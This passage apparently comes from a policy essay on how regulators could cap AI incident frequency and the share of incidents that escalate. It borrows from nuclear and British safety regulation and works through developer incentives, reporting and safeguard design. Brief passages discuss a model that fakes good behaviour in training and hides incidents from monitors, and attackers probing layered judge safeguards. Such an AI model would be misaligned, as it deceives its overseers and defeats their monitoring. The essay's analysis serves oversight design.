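For each of the 49 combinations, Dung and Mai argued from the literature whether the technique had a non-negligible chance of failing. They ran no experiments and call the analysis "highly exploratory". Counting the entries in their table gives:

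| Technique | How it works | Prone to | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers | 5 of 7 | 0 |
| AI feedback | A model rates the answers using written principles | 6 of 7 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 of 7 | 0 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a judge | 5 of 7 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal signals for concepts such as honesty | 2 of 7 | 0 |
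| Scientist AI | A model explains and answers questions but pursues no goals | 1 of 7 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger one on the results | 2 of 7 | 0 |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models, but they share five weaknesses, so using all three adds much less protection than it seems to. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses but cost far more. Debate and representation engineering mostly make up for each other's weaknesses, but both could fail if good behaviour doesn't carry over to new situations, a weakness of every technique except Scientist AI.

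The counts are rough. Dung and Mai's table marks iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both, which would double its count to four. Cost is an odd item to include, because a cheap technique can't make up for an expensive one that nobody adopts. Two techniques that share a weakness may still rarely fail together if the condition that triggers it is rare. The table shows where common causes might be but doesn't estimate c in the formula above.

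All seven techniques are meant to make the model itself behave well. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and other controls that limit harm from a badly aligned model, so their results don't show directly that prevention and mitigation fail together. But some of the conditions they list could plausibly cause both to fail. A model that had learned to fake good behaviour would pass its training, cause incidents after release and try to hide them from its monitors, so the same cause would raise both incident frequency and the escalation share.

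### Attackers who choose the incident

Human attackers choose when and how to act, and a badly aligned agent might too, but the analysis so far treats incidents as chance events. Brown and Cox (2011) point out in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that an attack's probability of success "given that it occurs" depends on how the attacker decides to attack.

Their example is a patient attacker. Suppose an attack has a 1 percent chance of success on most days and a 50 percent chance on one day in 100, when a defence happens to be down. Someone who attacks on random days, about once every 100 days, succeeds 1.5 percent of the time. Someone who waits for the day when the defence is down attacks just as often but succeeds 50 percent of the time. The share of attacks that succeed is more than 30 times higher, even though the frequency of incidents and the defences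 are the same.

This leads to a serious objection to studying correlated failures at all. If an attacker can find the rare case that defeats every safeguard and use it repeatedly, it hardly matters that the safeguards seldom fail together on average. In the mixture above, an attacker who always chose the unusual kind of incident would raise the share of incidents that become catastrophic from 0.006 to 0.5. Yang accepts the objection and warns that two nearly independent layers offer no assurance against an attack aimed at the cases both miss.

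As the objection says, a regulator shouldn't treat an average miss rate as a limit on what an attacker can do. But diverse safeguards still help, because attackers have to find the gap first. Suppose an attacker tries dangerous actions at random against Yang's safeguards. It would need 57 tries for a 95 percent chance of getting one past two judges, and 239 for the same chance against the rules and one judge. If the developer cut the attacker off after five tries, its chance of success would be 23 percent against two judges and 6 percent against the rules and one judge. Real attackers learn from their failures and would do better than this, but every failed try also gives the developer a chance to notice them.

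Brown and Cox give a case in which spreading out defences works better because the attacker is clever. The attacker can choose plan A, with a 30 percent chance of success, or plan B, with a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, cutting the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or prepare partly for both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000.

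Preparing for B looks best, since B is the more likely to succeed. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. Preparing only for B then saves 540,000 lives on average:

0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

Preparing for both saves 576,000:

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The advantage is small, and it disappears if the attacker can't learn much beforehand, in which case the defender should prepare for B alone. But the example shows that the best defence depends on what the attacker can find out, so a developer's estimate of its escalation share should include an assumption about that. Staged tests could supply some of the evidence if the testers were free to study the safeguards and keep trying.

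### Safeguards outside the developer

When safeguards share faults, adding one that has little in common with the others can reduce risk more than adding another of the same kind, even if the different one is not very good. The three safeguards in the earlier example all fail together with probability 0.0107. A fourth of the same kind, failing one time in ten, lowers that to 0.0101. An independent safeguard that fails half the time lowers it to 0.0054, and one that fails a fifth of the time lowers it to 0.0021.

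Yang found something similar in practice. Adding rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that panels of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86 percent of dangerous actions when used alone, but it caught a few that got past those panels. Dung and Mai likewise think research should often favour techniques that fail in different conditions over techniques that fail less often.

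Some of the most independent safeguards may belong to other organisations. A company that an agent breaks into has its own security staff, and a bank can stop a suspicious payment without knowing that an AI requested it. These organisations don't share the developer's management, deadlines or training data, and an attacker who has practised against the developer's monitors may not be prepared for theirs.

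Outside safeguards aren't always independent, though. If a victim relies on the developer to tell it about an intrusion, as the Australian agency did after the Medicare portal breach, a failure of the developer's monitoring also delays the victim's response. A bank may screen payments with the same model the agent runs on. Thousands of companies may use the same security software, so one flaw exposes them all.

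A regulator who wanted to give a developer credit for outside safeguards could test them assuming the developer's own had already failed. This would give the miss rate to use in the multiplication, which might be much higher than the rate on ordinary days. For a bank, the test would use payments requested by an agent that had already got past its developer's monitors, with no warning from the developer.

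## What each limit would reward developers for doing

The calculations so far treat a developer's behaviour as fixed. Once a regulator enforces limits on incident frequency and the escalation share, developers will look for easy ways to meet them, some of which would not make anyone safer. The NRC worried about one such problem when it approved a figure for containment failure in 1990.

### The Commission's warning about prevention

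On 15 June 1990, the Commission told its staff that it had no objection to a conditional containment failure probability of 0.1 for evolutionary reactors, provided they set the figure so that it did not discourage "additional emphasis on prevention" (Chilk, 1990, *Implementation of the Safety Goals*). It also thought risk estimates were too uncertain to use as licensing requirements. The approval, recorded eleven days later, repeated both conditions (Chilk, 1990, *Evolutionary Light Water Reactor (LWR) Certification Issues*).

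Neither memorandum explains how a limit on containment failure could discourage prevention, but the other numbers under discussion suggest a reason. The Commission's benchmark for core damage was 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. It refused to make 1 in 100,000 the standard for new designs, although it praised manufacturers for aiming at that figure voluntarily. If a manufacturer went further and reached 1 in a million, its design would satisfy the Commission's guideline of one large release per million reactor-years even if the containment failed every time. A strict limit of 0.1 on containment failure would still force the manufacturer to improve the containment until releases fell to 1 in 10 million, so its extra prevention would not relax the containment requirement. The 15 June memorandum warned against a containment figure so strict that it became a "de facto new" guideline for large releases,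 which fits this reading.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) had a different complaint. Its *Evolutionary Light Water Reactor Certification Issues* (1990) supported 0.1 as guidance for the staff but called the definition of the probability too imprecise to pass straight on to manufacturers. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the committee had proposed a similar limit of one in ten in 1987. In 1993 it argued that figures for both core damage and containment could keep a plant from having "great core protection but marginal containment performance". A fixed limit on the fraction can't fully satisfy both the committee, which didn't want very good prevention to excuse a weak containment, and the Commission, which didn't want to penalise a manufacturer for very good prevention.

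Reactor owners have their own reasons to prevent accidents, since core damage can ruin an expensive plant even if the containment holds. Taylor (1990), in *Evolutionary Light Water Reactor (LWR) Certification Issues*, notes that the Electric Power Research Institute called its core damage target an "investment protection goal". An AI developer may lose very little when one of its agents briefly gets into somebody else's system, so a rule that discourages prevention could do more harm in AI than it would have in nuclear power.

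### When fewer incidents mean a higher share

Suppose a developer has 100 incidents a year. Ninety are mild, each with a 0.001 chance of becoming a catastrophe, and ten are dangerous, each with a 0.05 chance. The expected number of catastrophes is:

90 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.59 a year

The escalation share is 0.59 / 100, or 0.0059, so the developer meets a share limit of 0.01. If it then prevents all 90 mild incidents, it becomes safer, with catastrophes falling from 0.59 to 0.50 a year, but the share rises to 0.50 / 10, or 0.05, which is five times the limit.

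The developer could prevent 45 of the mild incidents and still pass, but preventing a 46th would push the share of incidents that become catastrophic above 0.01. A developer that understood this would have a reason not to prevent the rest.

Preventing an incident raises the share if that incident was less likely than average to escalate, and lowers it if it was more likely. So the share limit does give developers one good incentive, to prevent the dangerous incidents first. If this developer prevented nine of its ten dangerous incidents instead, catastrophes would fall to 0.14 a year and the share to about 0.0015. But it may not know how to prevent those, while the mild ones may be easy to prevent.

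A supporter of the share limit could reply that the developer deserves to fail after preventing the mild incidents, because one in 20 of its remaining incidents becomes a catastrophe. That rate is alarming, but those ten incidents were just as dangerous the year before. The mistake was to pass the developer that year, when 90 mild incidents diluted the average.

A regulator could avoid the dilution by applying the limit of 0.01 to each kind of incident separately. The developer would then fail the limit for dangerous incidents from the start, and preventing mild ones would not change that. However, there would be less evidence about each kind. With ten dangerous incidents a year, a developer would need about 30 years to record the 299 incidents without a catastrophe that support a limit of 0.01. Developers would also have a reason to argue that a dangerous incident belonged in a milder category.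 Classification also mattered in a containment goal that Taylor describes for a General Electric reactor. The company averaged the failure probability over "credible" core damage sequences, so the result depended partly on which sequences counted as credible.

Adding a limit on incidents helps in some cases. With a limit of 50 a year, the developer has to prevent at least half of its 100 incidents. Preventing 50 mild ones would leave the share at 0.0108, above the limit of 0.01, but preventing 49 mild ones and one dangerous one would bring it down to 0.0098. To meet both limits, the developer therefore has to prevent at least one dangerous incident. After that, the share limit again discourages it from preventing mild incidents, because preventing two more would raise the share above 0.01.

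Rules without numbers can create the same kind of incentive. The NRC's minutes of the 2000 meeting on defence in depth describe a proposed requirement that safety at the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository should not "wholly depend" on any single barrier. Apostolakis and Garrick worried that this would discourage the builders from providing one barrier good enough to meet the goal alone. Budnitz thought the wording acceptable because it would allow two such barriers. Thomas Murley, who had directed the NRC's reactor regulation office, was uneasy about setting numerical goals for separate levels of defence. He considered defence in depth a good way to think about safety but a poor legal requirement.

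Murley's view is too cautious if the alternative is a single ceiling that a developer can meet through prevention alone, using an estimate that nobody can check. But the arithmetic above is a good reason not to enforce a share limit automatically. A regulator should at least find out whether the share rose because mitigation got worse or because mild incidents became less common.

### What developers would report

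A developer can also change its reported numbers without changing its safety. Suppose the same developer, with 90 mild and 10 dangerous incidents, faces limits of 50 incidents a year and a catastrophic share of 0.01. Suppose also that investigators correctly judge how close each reported incident came to catastrophe, but see only what the developer reports.

| What the developer does | Reported incidents | Estimated share | Result | Implied catastrophes a year |
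|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports everything | 100 | 0.0059 | Fails on incidents | 0.59 |
| Hides 50 mild incidents | 50 | 0.0108 | Fails on share | 0.54 |
| Adds 100 harmless reports | 200 | 0.0030 | Fails on incidents | 0.59 |
| Hides 5 dangerous incidents | 95 | 0.0036 | Fails on incidents | 0.34 |
| Hides 45 mild and 5 dangerous | 50 | 0.0059 | Passes | 0.30 |

Using both limits discourages developers from hiding mild incidents or adding trivial reports. Hiding mild incidents lowers the reported incident rate but raises the share that become catastrophic, and adding trivial reports does the opposite. Hiding dangerous incidents lowers both numbers, so combining the limits does not discourage it.

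This result weakens the case for paired limits. Hiding mild incidents or adding harmless ones barely changes the implied number of catastrophes, so a regulator with a single ceiling on that number would have little reason to worry about either. Hiding dangerous incidents does change the number, but the second limit doesn't help with that. The second limit is also a weak check on hiding mild incidents, because a developer that hid 49 of them along with one dangerous incident would pass both limits.

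The check works better if dangerous incidents are hard to hide. A developer may be able to conceal an intrusion that nearly caused a blackout, though it couldn't conceal the blackout itself.

One advantage of a share limit is that it gives developers a reason to report mild incidents, since these lower the share that become catastrophic. A limit on incidents alone gives developers a reason to conceal every mild incident. In the hospital study that classed 82 percent of reported incidents as harmless, leaving those out would have cut the count by that much but made the share causing major harm about 5.6 times as high. With both limits in place, a developer well below its incident limit would therefore probably report mild incidents freely, while one close to it would be tempted to hide them. Developers could also report too much and overwhelm investigators with trivial cases.

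### How other industries get people to report

Other industries have faced the conflict between learning from incidents and punishing companies for them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviews nine safety-critical American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare, and compares who reports, whether the law requires them to, who learns the reporter's identity and what happens afterwards. Few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable. People who expect a fine have a reason not to report voluntarily, so an industry may need a separate system for each purpose.

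American aviation has such a system for learning, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, chose NASA to run it. NASA can guarantee that reporters stay anonymous and offer them some protection from liability. The review calls this the "gold standard" for a voluntary system run by a body other than the regulator, and says choosing NASA helped build trust.

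The review also warns that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. A regulator that had publicly promised no more than 50 incidents a year would have this incentive, since a 51st report would embarrass it as well as the developer.

These case studies support keeping punishment away from voluntary reports, but they cannot show how many reports a hard limit would deter. AI regulators also cannot enforce a limit without knowing which developer had which incident, and confidential reporting would not give them that information. It may be best for a separate body to collect near-miss reports in confidence and publish industry totals, while the regulator enforces the limits using developers' logs and its own tests.

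Those tests could check honesty as well as safety. If outside testers staged ten dangerous incidents without telling the developer, and the developer normally hid half of such incidents, it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of reporting all ten. This works only if the developer can't tell the staged incidents from real ones.

Reports from other people provide a second check. With pesticides, farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and state governments all contribute information, because no single group sees all of the harm. For AI, victims and security companies could do the same. Suppose a developer reports 30 dangerous incidents, outsiders report 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The developer has reported 60 percent of the incidents that outsiders know about. If it reported the rest at the same rate, the total is:

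30 × 20 / 12 = 50

So about 20 dangerous incidents are missing from the developer's reports. The method works better against careless concealment than determined concealment, because a determined developer would report everything outsiders were likely to find and hide the rest. All 20 outside reports would then match its own list, and the estimate would fall to 30.

Fines for hiding incidents would also have to be large. If exceeding a limit would cost a developer $50 million in lost business, and a hidden incident has a 20 percent chance of coming to light, the fine would have to exceed $250 million for hiding the incident to cost more, on average, than reporting it. California caps its fine for violating a published safety framework at $1 million per violation.

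### Responsibility for other people's defences

Even with honest reports, the escalation share depends on more than the developer's own work, because victims and other organisations also limit the harm. If a cyberattack shuts down a hospital, for example, other hospitals may take its patients, and a government may help restore its systems.

The table below uses invented probabilities. The last step's probability is the chance of a catastrophe if neither the developer nor the victim stops the agent.

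| Case | Developer fails to stop it | Victim fails to contain it | Catastrophe follows | Escalation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions at banks | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Intrusions at small hospitals | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Small hospitals, with better monitoring by the developer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

Under a share limit of 0.0003, the developer passes if its agents break into banks but fails if they break into small hospitals, even after it halves its own failures. The developer in the last row could also get undeserved credit if a government programme made hospitals as secure as banks, because it could then let its own failure rate rise from 0.1 to 0.5 without raising its share.

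Reactor regulators tried to separate what a plant's owner controls from the conditions around the site. In its instructions of 15 June 1990, the Commission supported an objective based on the release from the plant, excluding the characteristics of the site. According to the NRC's history, its staff tried to define a large release by looking for an amount that could kill at least one person at a representative site, but they abandoned the attempt. The later measure for operating plants, large early release frequency, again included some outside conditions, because the speed of an evacuation depends partly on roads and emergency services that the plant's owner may not control.

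An AI regulator could use a representative victim in a similar way. It might assume that every victim fails to contain 20 percent of intrusions, whoever the real victims were, and judge developers on the rest of the calculation. This would be fairer to developers and make their results easier to compare. However, the risk to the public depends on the real defences. If hospitals actually fail to contain half of all intrusions, the regulator has to use that figure to estimate how many catastrophes to expect, and may have to tighten the developer's limit to compensate.

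Using a representative victim would also remove some incentives, both useful and harmful. A developer that answers for the actual outcome has a reason to warn victims quickly, help them repair the damage and share information with network defenders. It also has a reason to stop selling to hospitals or to keep its agents away from them, which could deprive the least protected organisations of useful tools. A regulator that used a representative victim could restore the incentive to warn quickly by setting a separate deadline for warnings, since the developer controls that part of the victim's defence. In the Medicare case, OpenAI emailed the Australian agency at least 29 days after it had recorded the breach.

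A developer controls almost none of the mitigation after its model has given someone usable help with a weapon, or after people have downloaded the model to their own computers, so it could do more good by preventing these incidents. It might make sense to give governments a target for the share of weapons incidents that become catastrophic, and to limit how often developers' models can provide such help.

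### Small developers and popular models

A yearly limit on the number of incidents would be harder to meet for developers whose models are used more. Suppose every developer may have ten incidents a year. A large developer whose agents perform a billion tasks a year can have at most one incident per 100 million tasks. A small developer whose agents perform 10 million tasks can have one per million, a rate 100 times as high.

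That is reasonable to the extent that the public cares about the total number of incidents, but the rule can increase that total. Suppose the large developer is at the limit and turns away new customers with 100 million tasks, which it would have performed with one incident. If ten new small developers share the work instead, with one incident per million tasks, they cause 100 incidents and all stay within the limit. A large company could also split itself into subsidiaries or license its model to many smaller firms, each with its own allowance. To prevent this, the regulator would have to count related companies together and decide when a modified copy is still the same model.

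A limit per task would remove these advantages, but small developers could exceed it by chance. Suppose the limit is one incident per 10 million tasks, and two developers have a true rate of half that. The first performs a billion tasks a year and expects 50 incidents, so it will almost never exceed its allowance of 100. The second performs a million tasks a year and has about a 5 percent chance of an incident each year, but a single incident would put its observed rate at ten times the limit. A regulator could average over several years, though a young company may not have enough records.

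Testing mitigation also favours large companies. To support a share limit of 0.01, a developer of any size would need to stage 299 incidents and mitigate every one successfully. At an invented price of $10,000 per incident, that would cost about $3 million, which would be trivial for the largest developers but could exclude a start-up. Exempting small developers would be risky, because a small company can build a dangerous product on someone else's model. It would be better to let such a company rely on the original developer's test results, provided it uses the same safeguards and gives the model no new permissions.

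Limits on misuse can also reward developers for moving a problem elsewhere. If a developer makes its accounts harder to open and 30 criminals switch to a competitor, its incident count falls, but the total across all developers may not. The easiest way to lower its count further might be to refuse every request about hacking. Network defenders make many such requests, and without the tool they might contain fewer intrusions. A larger share of incidents across all developers could then become catastrophic, even though this developer would have fewer incidents.

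## Other ways to write the rule

A regulator can require some protection both before and after an incident begins without capping the share of incidents that become catastrophic. The table compares paired limits with four other rules.

| Rule | What it limits | Evidence needed | Failure it prevents | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired limits | Incidents a year and the share that become catastrophic | Incident records and staged tests | Relying on prevention alone or mitigation alone | A developer can fail by preventing mild incidents |
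| Two frequencies | Incidents a year and catastrophes a year | Incident records and an estimate of catastrophe frequency | Frequent incidents and a high total risk | No mitigation, if incidents seem rare enough |
| Severity line | How often harm of each size or greater may happen | Estimated frequencies for every size of harm | Frequent harm just below the catastrophe threshold | Relying on one safeguard |
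| Fixed standard | How well mitigation performs in a set test | Test results | Missing or slow mitigation | Frequent incidents, and incidents unlike the tests |
| Action levels | What a developer may keep doing after a serious precursor | An investigation of each incident | Ignored warnings | A catastrophe that comes without warning |

### A share or a second frequency

The American figures for operating reactors are two frequencies. Suppose an AI regulator also set limits on two frequencies, 0.05 incidents and 0.005 catastrophes a year. A developer with 0.004 incidents a year and no mitigation would pass, because it would have 0.004 catastrophes a year. It would fail a limit of 0.25 on the share of incidents that become catastrophes, because all of its incidents would.

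The share limit isn't always stricter. A developer with 0.04 incidents a year and a catastrophic share of 0.2 would meet limits of 0.05 incidents a year and a share of 0.25, but its 0.008 catastrophes a year would break the two-frequency rule. To guarantee no more than 0.005 catastrophes a year, the regulator would have to lower the share limit to 0.1 or add a third limit, on catastrophes per year.

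Limiting two frequencies avoids the main defect of a ratio, which is that preventing a mild incident can push a developer over the limit. But it is harder to gather evidence that a developer meets the frequency limits. The developer with no mitigation passes only if the regulator believes its figure of 0.004, and supporting that figure from experience would take about 750 years without an incident. By contrast, 11 staged intrusions without a miss would support a share below 0.25 for intrusions of that kind. The best argument for a share limit may be that outsiders can test part of what it requires.

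A regulator could also require a second safeguard without giving a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. Under a similar rule about catastrophes, the developer with no mitigation would fail, but one whose monitor missed nine intrusions in ten might pass.

### Limits for every size of harm

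Two frequencies leave a gap between them. If a catastrophe means at least $1 billion of damage, a developer with 0.04 incidents a year that each cost $900 million has no catastrophes and passes. A severity line closes the gap by setting a limit for every size of loss:

F(S) ≤ k / S^a

F(S) is the yearly frequency of incidents that cost S or more, k sets the height of the line, and a sets its slope. With k at $5 million a year and a at 1, the limit is 0.005 incidents a year for losses of at least $1 billion and about 0.0056 for losses of at least $900 million. The developer's 0.04 is about seven times the latter limit.

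A line also catches heavy tails that the two-frequency rule would miss. Suppose a developer has 0.004 incidents a year that cost at least $1 billion, and its losses follow a power law with an exponent of 0.7. It would have about 0.0008 incidents a year that cost at least $10 billion, which is above the line's limit of 0.0005.

With a slope of 1, each tenfold range of losses can contribute about the same expected damage. A steeper line sets stricter limits on the largest events. If the slope a were 2 and the limit at $1 billion stayed the same, the limit at $10 billion would fall from 0.0005 to 0.00005. *Societal risk criteria*, a page by the consultancy Risktec, explains that a steep line favours designs with less potential to kill many people at once.

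Britain has used such lines for decades. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, plots the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people against N. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is estimated to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. HSE based this limit on industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, so an AI regulator couldn't simply adopt it.

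The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, uses a stepped version. A consultation draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), gives these figures for accidents at one facility, by the radiation dose to a person off the site in millisieverts (mSv):

| Dose | Unacceptable above, per year | Broadly acceptable below, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 mSv | 1 | 1 in 100 |
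| 1 to 10 mSv | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 to 100 mSv | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 to 1,000 mSv | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Over 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The limit falls tenfold when the dose rises tenfold, which is a slope of 1. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually, ONR's two boundaries are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. Extending HSE's figure for 50 deaths with a slope of 1 would allow 1 in 10,000 a year for 100 deaths, so ONR's upper boundary is ten times stricter.

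These steps concern radiation doses, and ONR lets operators choose whether to add core damage frequency as a measure. A plant could therefore meet the off-site figures by relying mostly on prevention or mostly on containment. ONR addresses this separately by expecting several independent barriers. An AI regulator with a severity line would need a similar second rule.

It would also need estimates for losses that nobody has seen. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends mapping likelihood to severity with a margin of safety, but warns that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad range. If experts estimate a developer's rate of billion-dollar incidents at between 0.0005 and 0.05 a year, the regulator can't tell whether the developer meets a limit of 0.005 a year. The regulator could require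 the top of the range to be below the limit, which would be cautious but might fail every developer.

### Reducing risk below the limit

British regulators don't treat everything below the upper boundary as good enough. HSE divides risks into three regions, and for one person's yearly risk of death it suggests these boundaries:

| Region | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
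| Tolerable | Between the two | Between the two |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

In the tolerable region, a company has to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. This legal duty applies in the other regions too, but regulators spend little effort on risks that are already very low. HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the death rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. Most of the pressure to improve therefore comes from the duty to keep reducing risk.

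"Far more" has no exact legal meaning. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) starts from a suggestion by a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor to use a factor of 10 for high risks. For the developer with 0.004 incidents a year and no mitigation, monitoring that cut the catastrophic share from 1 to 0.25 would prevent 0.003 catastrophes a year. If each catastrophe costs $1 billion, that is worth $3 million a year. With a factor of 10, the developer would have to install the monitoring unless it cost more than $30 million a year.

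This could secure mitigation without a fixed share, and it wouldn't penalise good prevention. If the developer had only 0.0001 incidents a year, the same monitoring would be worth $75,000 and the developer would have to spend at most $750,000 on it. But a developer could escape the duty by underestimating its incidents. ONR guards against this by expecting companies to start with established good practice and use cost calculations to decide whether to go further. Frontier AI has less established practice to start from, since Ziosi and colleagues find a notable lack of stable scientific consensus.

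HSE's figures for individuals would also be the wrong ones to copy. Suppose a developer causes 0.005 catastrophes a year, each killing 60 people in a country of 300 million. The average person's yearly risk is:

0.005 × 60 / 300,000,000 = 1 in a billion

That is a thousand times below the "broadly acceptable" boundary, even though the developer would cause a mass-casualty event every 200 years. AI regulators would need limits on societal risk, meaning the risk of many deaths in one event. British practice is less firm on societal risk than one would expect from the numbers. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, describes a policy of not enforcing risk reduction when a risk is purely societal.

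### The 24-hour containment test

When NRC staff proposed the figure of 0.1 for containment failure, they also offered an alternative that they thought gave comparable protection. Under the alternative, Taylor writes, stresses in the containment must stay within Service Level C, a limit set by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, for at least 24 hours after core damage begins. After that, the containment must still be a barrier against the uncontrolled release of radioactive material.

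To check the stresses, engineers assume that a severe accident has happened, work out the pressure and temperature inside the containment, and compare the resulting stresses with the limit. They don't need to estimate how often the containment would fail. But somebody has to choose which accidents to assume, and that still requires a judgement about probability, because the staff wanted the containment to withstand "most credible" challenges.

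The test also depended on the building material. Service Level C applied only to metal containments, so the staff had to develop a comparable limit for concrete. Klamerus's *Containment performance of prototypical reactor containments subjected to severe accident conditions* compared three pressures for each of six surrogate designs: its design pressure, the pressure at which it exceeded the stress limit and the pressure it could ultimately withstand. The differences between these pressures matter because two containments can pass the same stress test with different amounts of strength to spare.

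An AI regulator could write a similar standard for agents that break into other organisations' systems. Here is an invented version:

- Outside testers stage intrusions without warning, using an agent as capable as the developer's best.
- The developer detects each intrusion within 20 minutes and halts the agent within another five.
- For the next 24 hours, neither the agent nor any copy of it can act, and the developer warns the victim which passwords the agent took.

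The second requirement corresponds roughly to the stress limit, and the third to the continuing barrier. OpenAI's response to the 20 September incident would have met the detection deadline but missed the deadline for halting the agent.

A time limit would need regular revision, much as the stress limit needed a different version for concrete. An agent that takes 100 actions a minute can take 2,500 in 25 minutes, while one ten times as fast can take 25,000. It might be better to limit the number of actions an agent can take between breaking in and being halted.

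Unlike a yearly average, a fixed standard applies all the time. Suppose a developer's escalation share is normally 0.01 but rises to 1 for three days a year while its monitoring is off. If incidents are equally likely every day, the yearly average is about 0.018, which is within a limit of 0.02. The fixed standard would forbid the three-day gap. HSE takes this approach to machinery. If good practice requires a guard over moving parts, the guard must be in place however briefly the machine runs.

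Regulators can combine a test with a probability. A reactor's containment might fail if molten fuel sprays out of the reactor under pressure and rapidly heats the containment's air. For one group of Westinghouse plants, the NRC considered this problem resolved if the conditional probability of containment failure was below 0.1. A plant could pass at the screening stage if its estimate was below 0.01, and otherwise needed a more detailed analysis. An AI regulator could similarly accept a cheap automated test with a strict pass mark, and require tests with realistic intrusions only for developers who missed that mark.

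However, passing each test doesn't guarantee a low total probability of failure. If mitigation could fail in five independent ways, each with probability 0.09, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 0.38.

A fixed standard also puts no limit on how often incidents begin. A developer whose agents broke into 1,000 companies a year could pass if it stopped each intrusion in time, so the regulator would still need a limit on incidents.

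For deliberate misuse, fixed standards look more promising than numerical risk limits. ONR has a lot of experience with risk figures, but it doesn't use its numerical risk framework for security, because an "intelligent adversary" plans ahead in ways that make such estimates unsuitable. It instead considers the current threat, how attractive and vulnerable the targets are, and the harm an attack could do. This reasoning applies to human attackers and perhaps also to agents that try to evade their monitors. However, clever opponents can still look for whatever a fixed standard doesn't test.

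### Action after a serious precursor

A regulator could also leave the overall risk without a numerical limit and decide in advance what happens after a serious precursor. Investigators would estimate how likely each incident was to become a catastrophe, and the result would determine the response. With invented figures:

| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Required action |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Report the cause and fix it within 30 days |
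| At least 1 in 100 | Withdraw the permission the agent misused until outsiders have tested the fix |
| At least 1 in 10 | Suspend the model |

Suppose a fault causes two serious incidents a year, each with a 1 in 50 chance of catastrophe. If the developer left the fault alone for five years, it would cause 10 incidents and an expected 0.2 catastrophes. Removing it after the first incident would cut the expected number of catastrophes to 0.02. But if the developer had no mitigation, the first incident would be the catastrophe, and no earlier warning would trigger the rule. Action levels therefore work best when mitigation already makes near misses much more common than catastrophes.

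British nuclear regulation has a similar rule, but it is triggered by a high risk estimate rather than an event. If a plant's estimated risk is above the upper boundary, ONR lets it keep operating only when no reasonably practicable measure would reduce the risk in the short term. The operator also needs a plan to reduce the risk as soon as it reasonably can, and ONR considers shutting the plant. ONR recognises that shutting down doesn't help at some sites, such as stores of hazardous material. AI regulators would have the same difficulty with a model that people had already downloaded.

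Developers would have an incentive to argue that an incident's chance of becoming a catastrophe was 0.009 rather than 0.01. Some triggers should therefore be simple facts, such as an agent running for a day inside another company's system without anyone noticing. Deadlines for fixes would also need monitoring. ONR tells its inspectors to be cautious when an operator repeatedly extends a period of higher risk because it hasn't finished the work.

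### One developer or the whole industry

If a limit applies to each developer separately, the total risk depends on how many developers there are. If each of 20 developers is allowed 0.0001 expected catastrophes a year, the total is 0.002 a year, or one every 500 years on average. If each developer has five models and the limit applies to each model, the total is 0.01 a year, or one a century. These expected frequencies add up even if the developers' safeguards share faults, although a shared fault could cause several catastrophes at once.

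In the earlier example, the same addition gives an alarming total. Twenty developers with 0.005 catastrophes a year each would cause one every ten years. With 0.05 incidents a year each and a catastrophic share of 0.25, they would cause one every four years. A regulator should therefore decide what total is tolerable and calculate each developer's limit from it. If the whole industry could cause no more than 0.0001 catastrophes a year, an equal split among 20 developers would give each one a limit of 0.000005 a year.

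In 1988, British regulators suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years would be just tolerable for a whole programme of modern reactors. By 1992 they preferred a limit for each plant, because competing companies would propose new stations one at a time and nobody knew how risky future designs would be. Both reasons apply to AI, and an AI regulator also can't know how many developers there will be.

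A limit for each developer must specify which systems count toward it. HSE applies its 50-death figure to a "single major industrial activity", which can mean all the chemical units that one company controls at one location, or a whole pipeline. Location means little for AI, so control of the systems is probably the better test. A regulator could count all the models and agents that a company and its subsidiaries operate, including those they use only internally.

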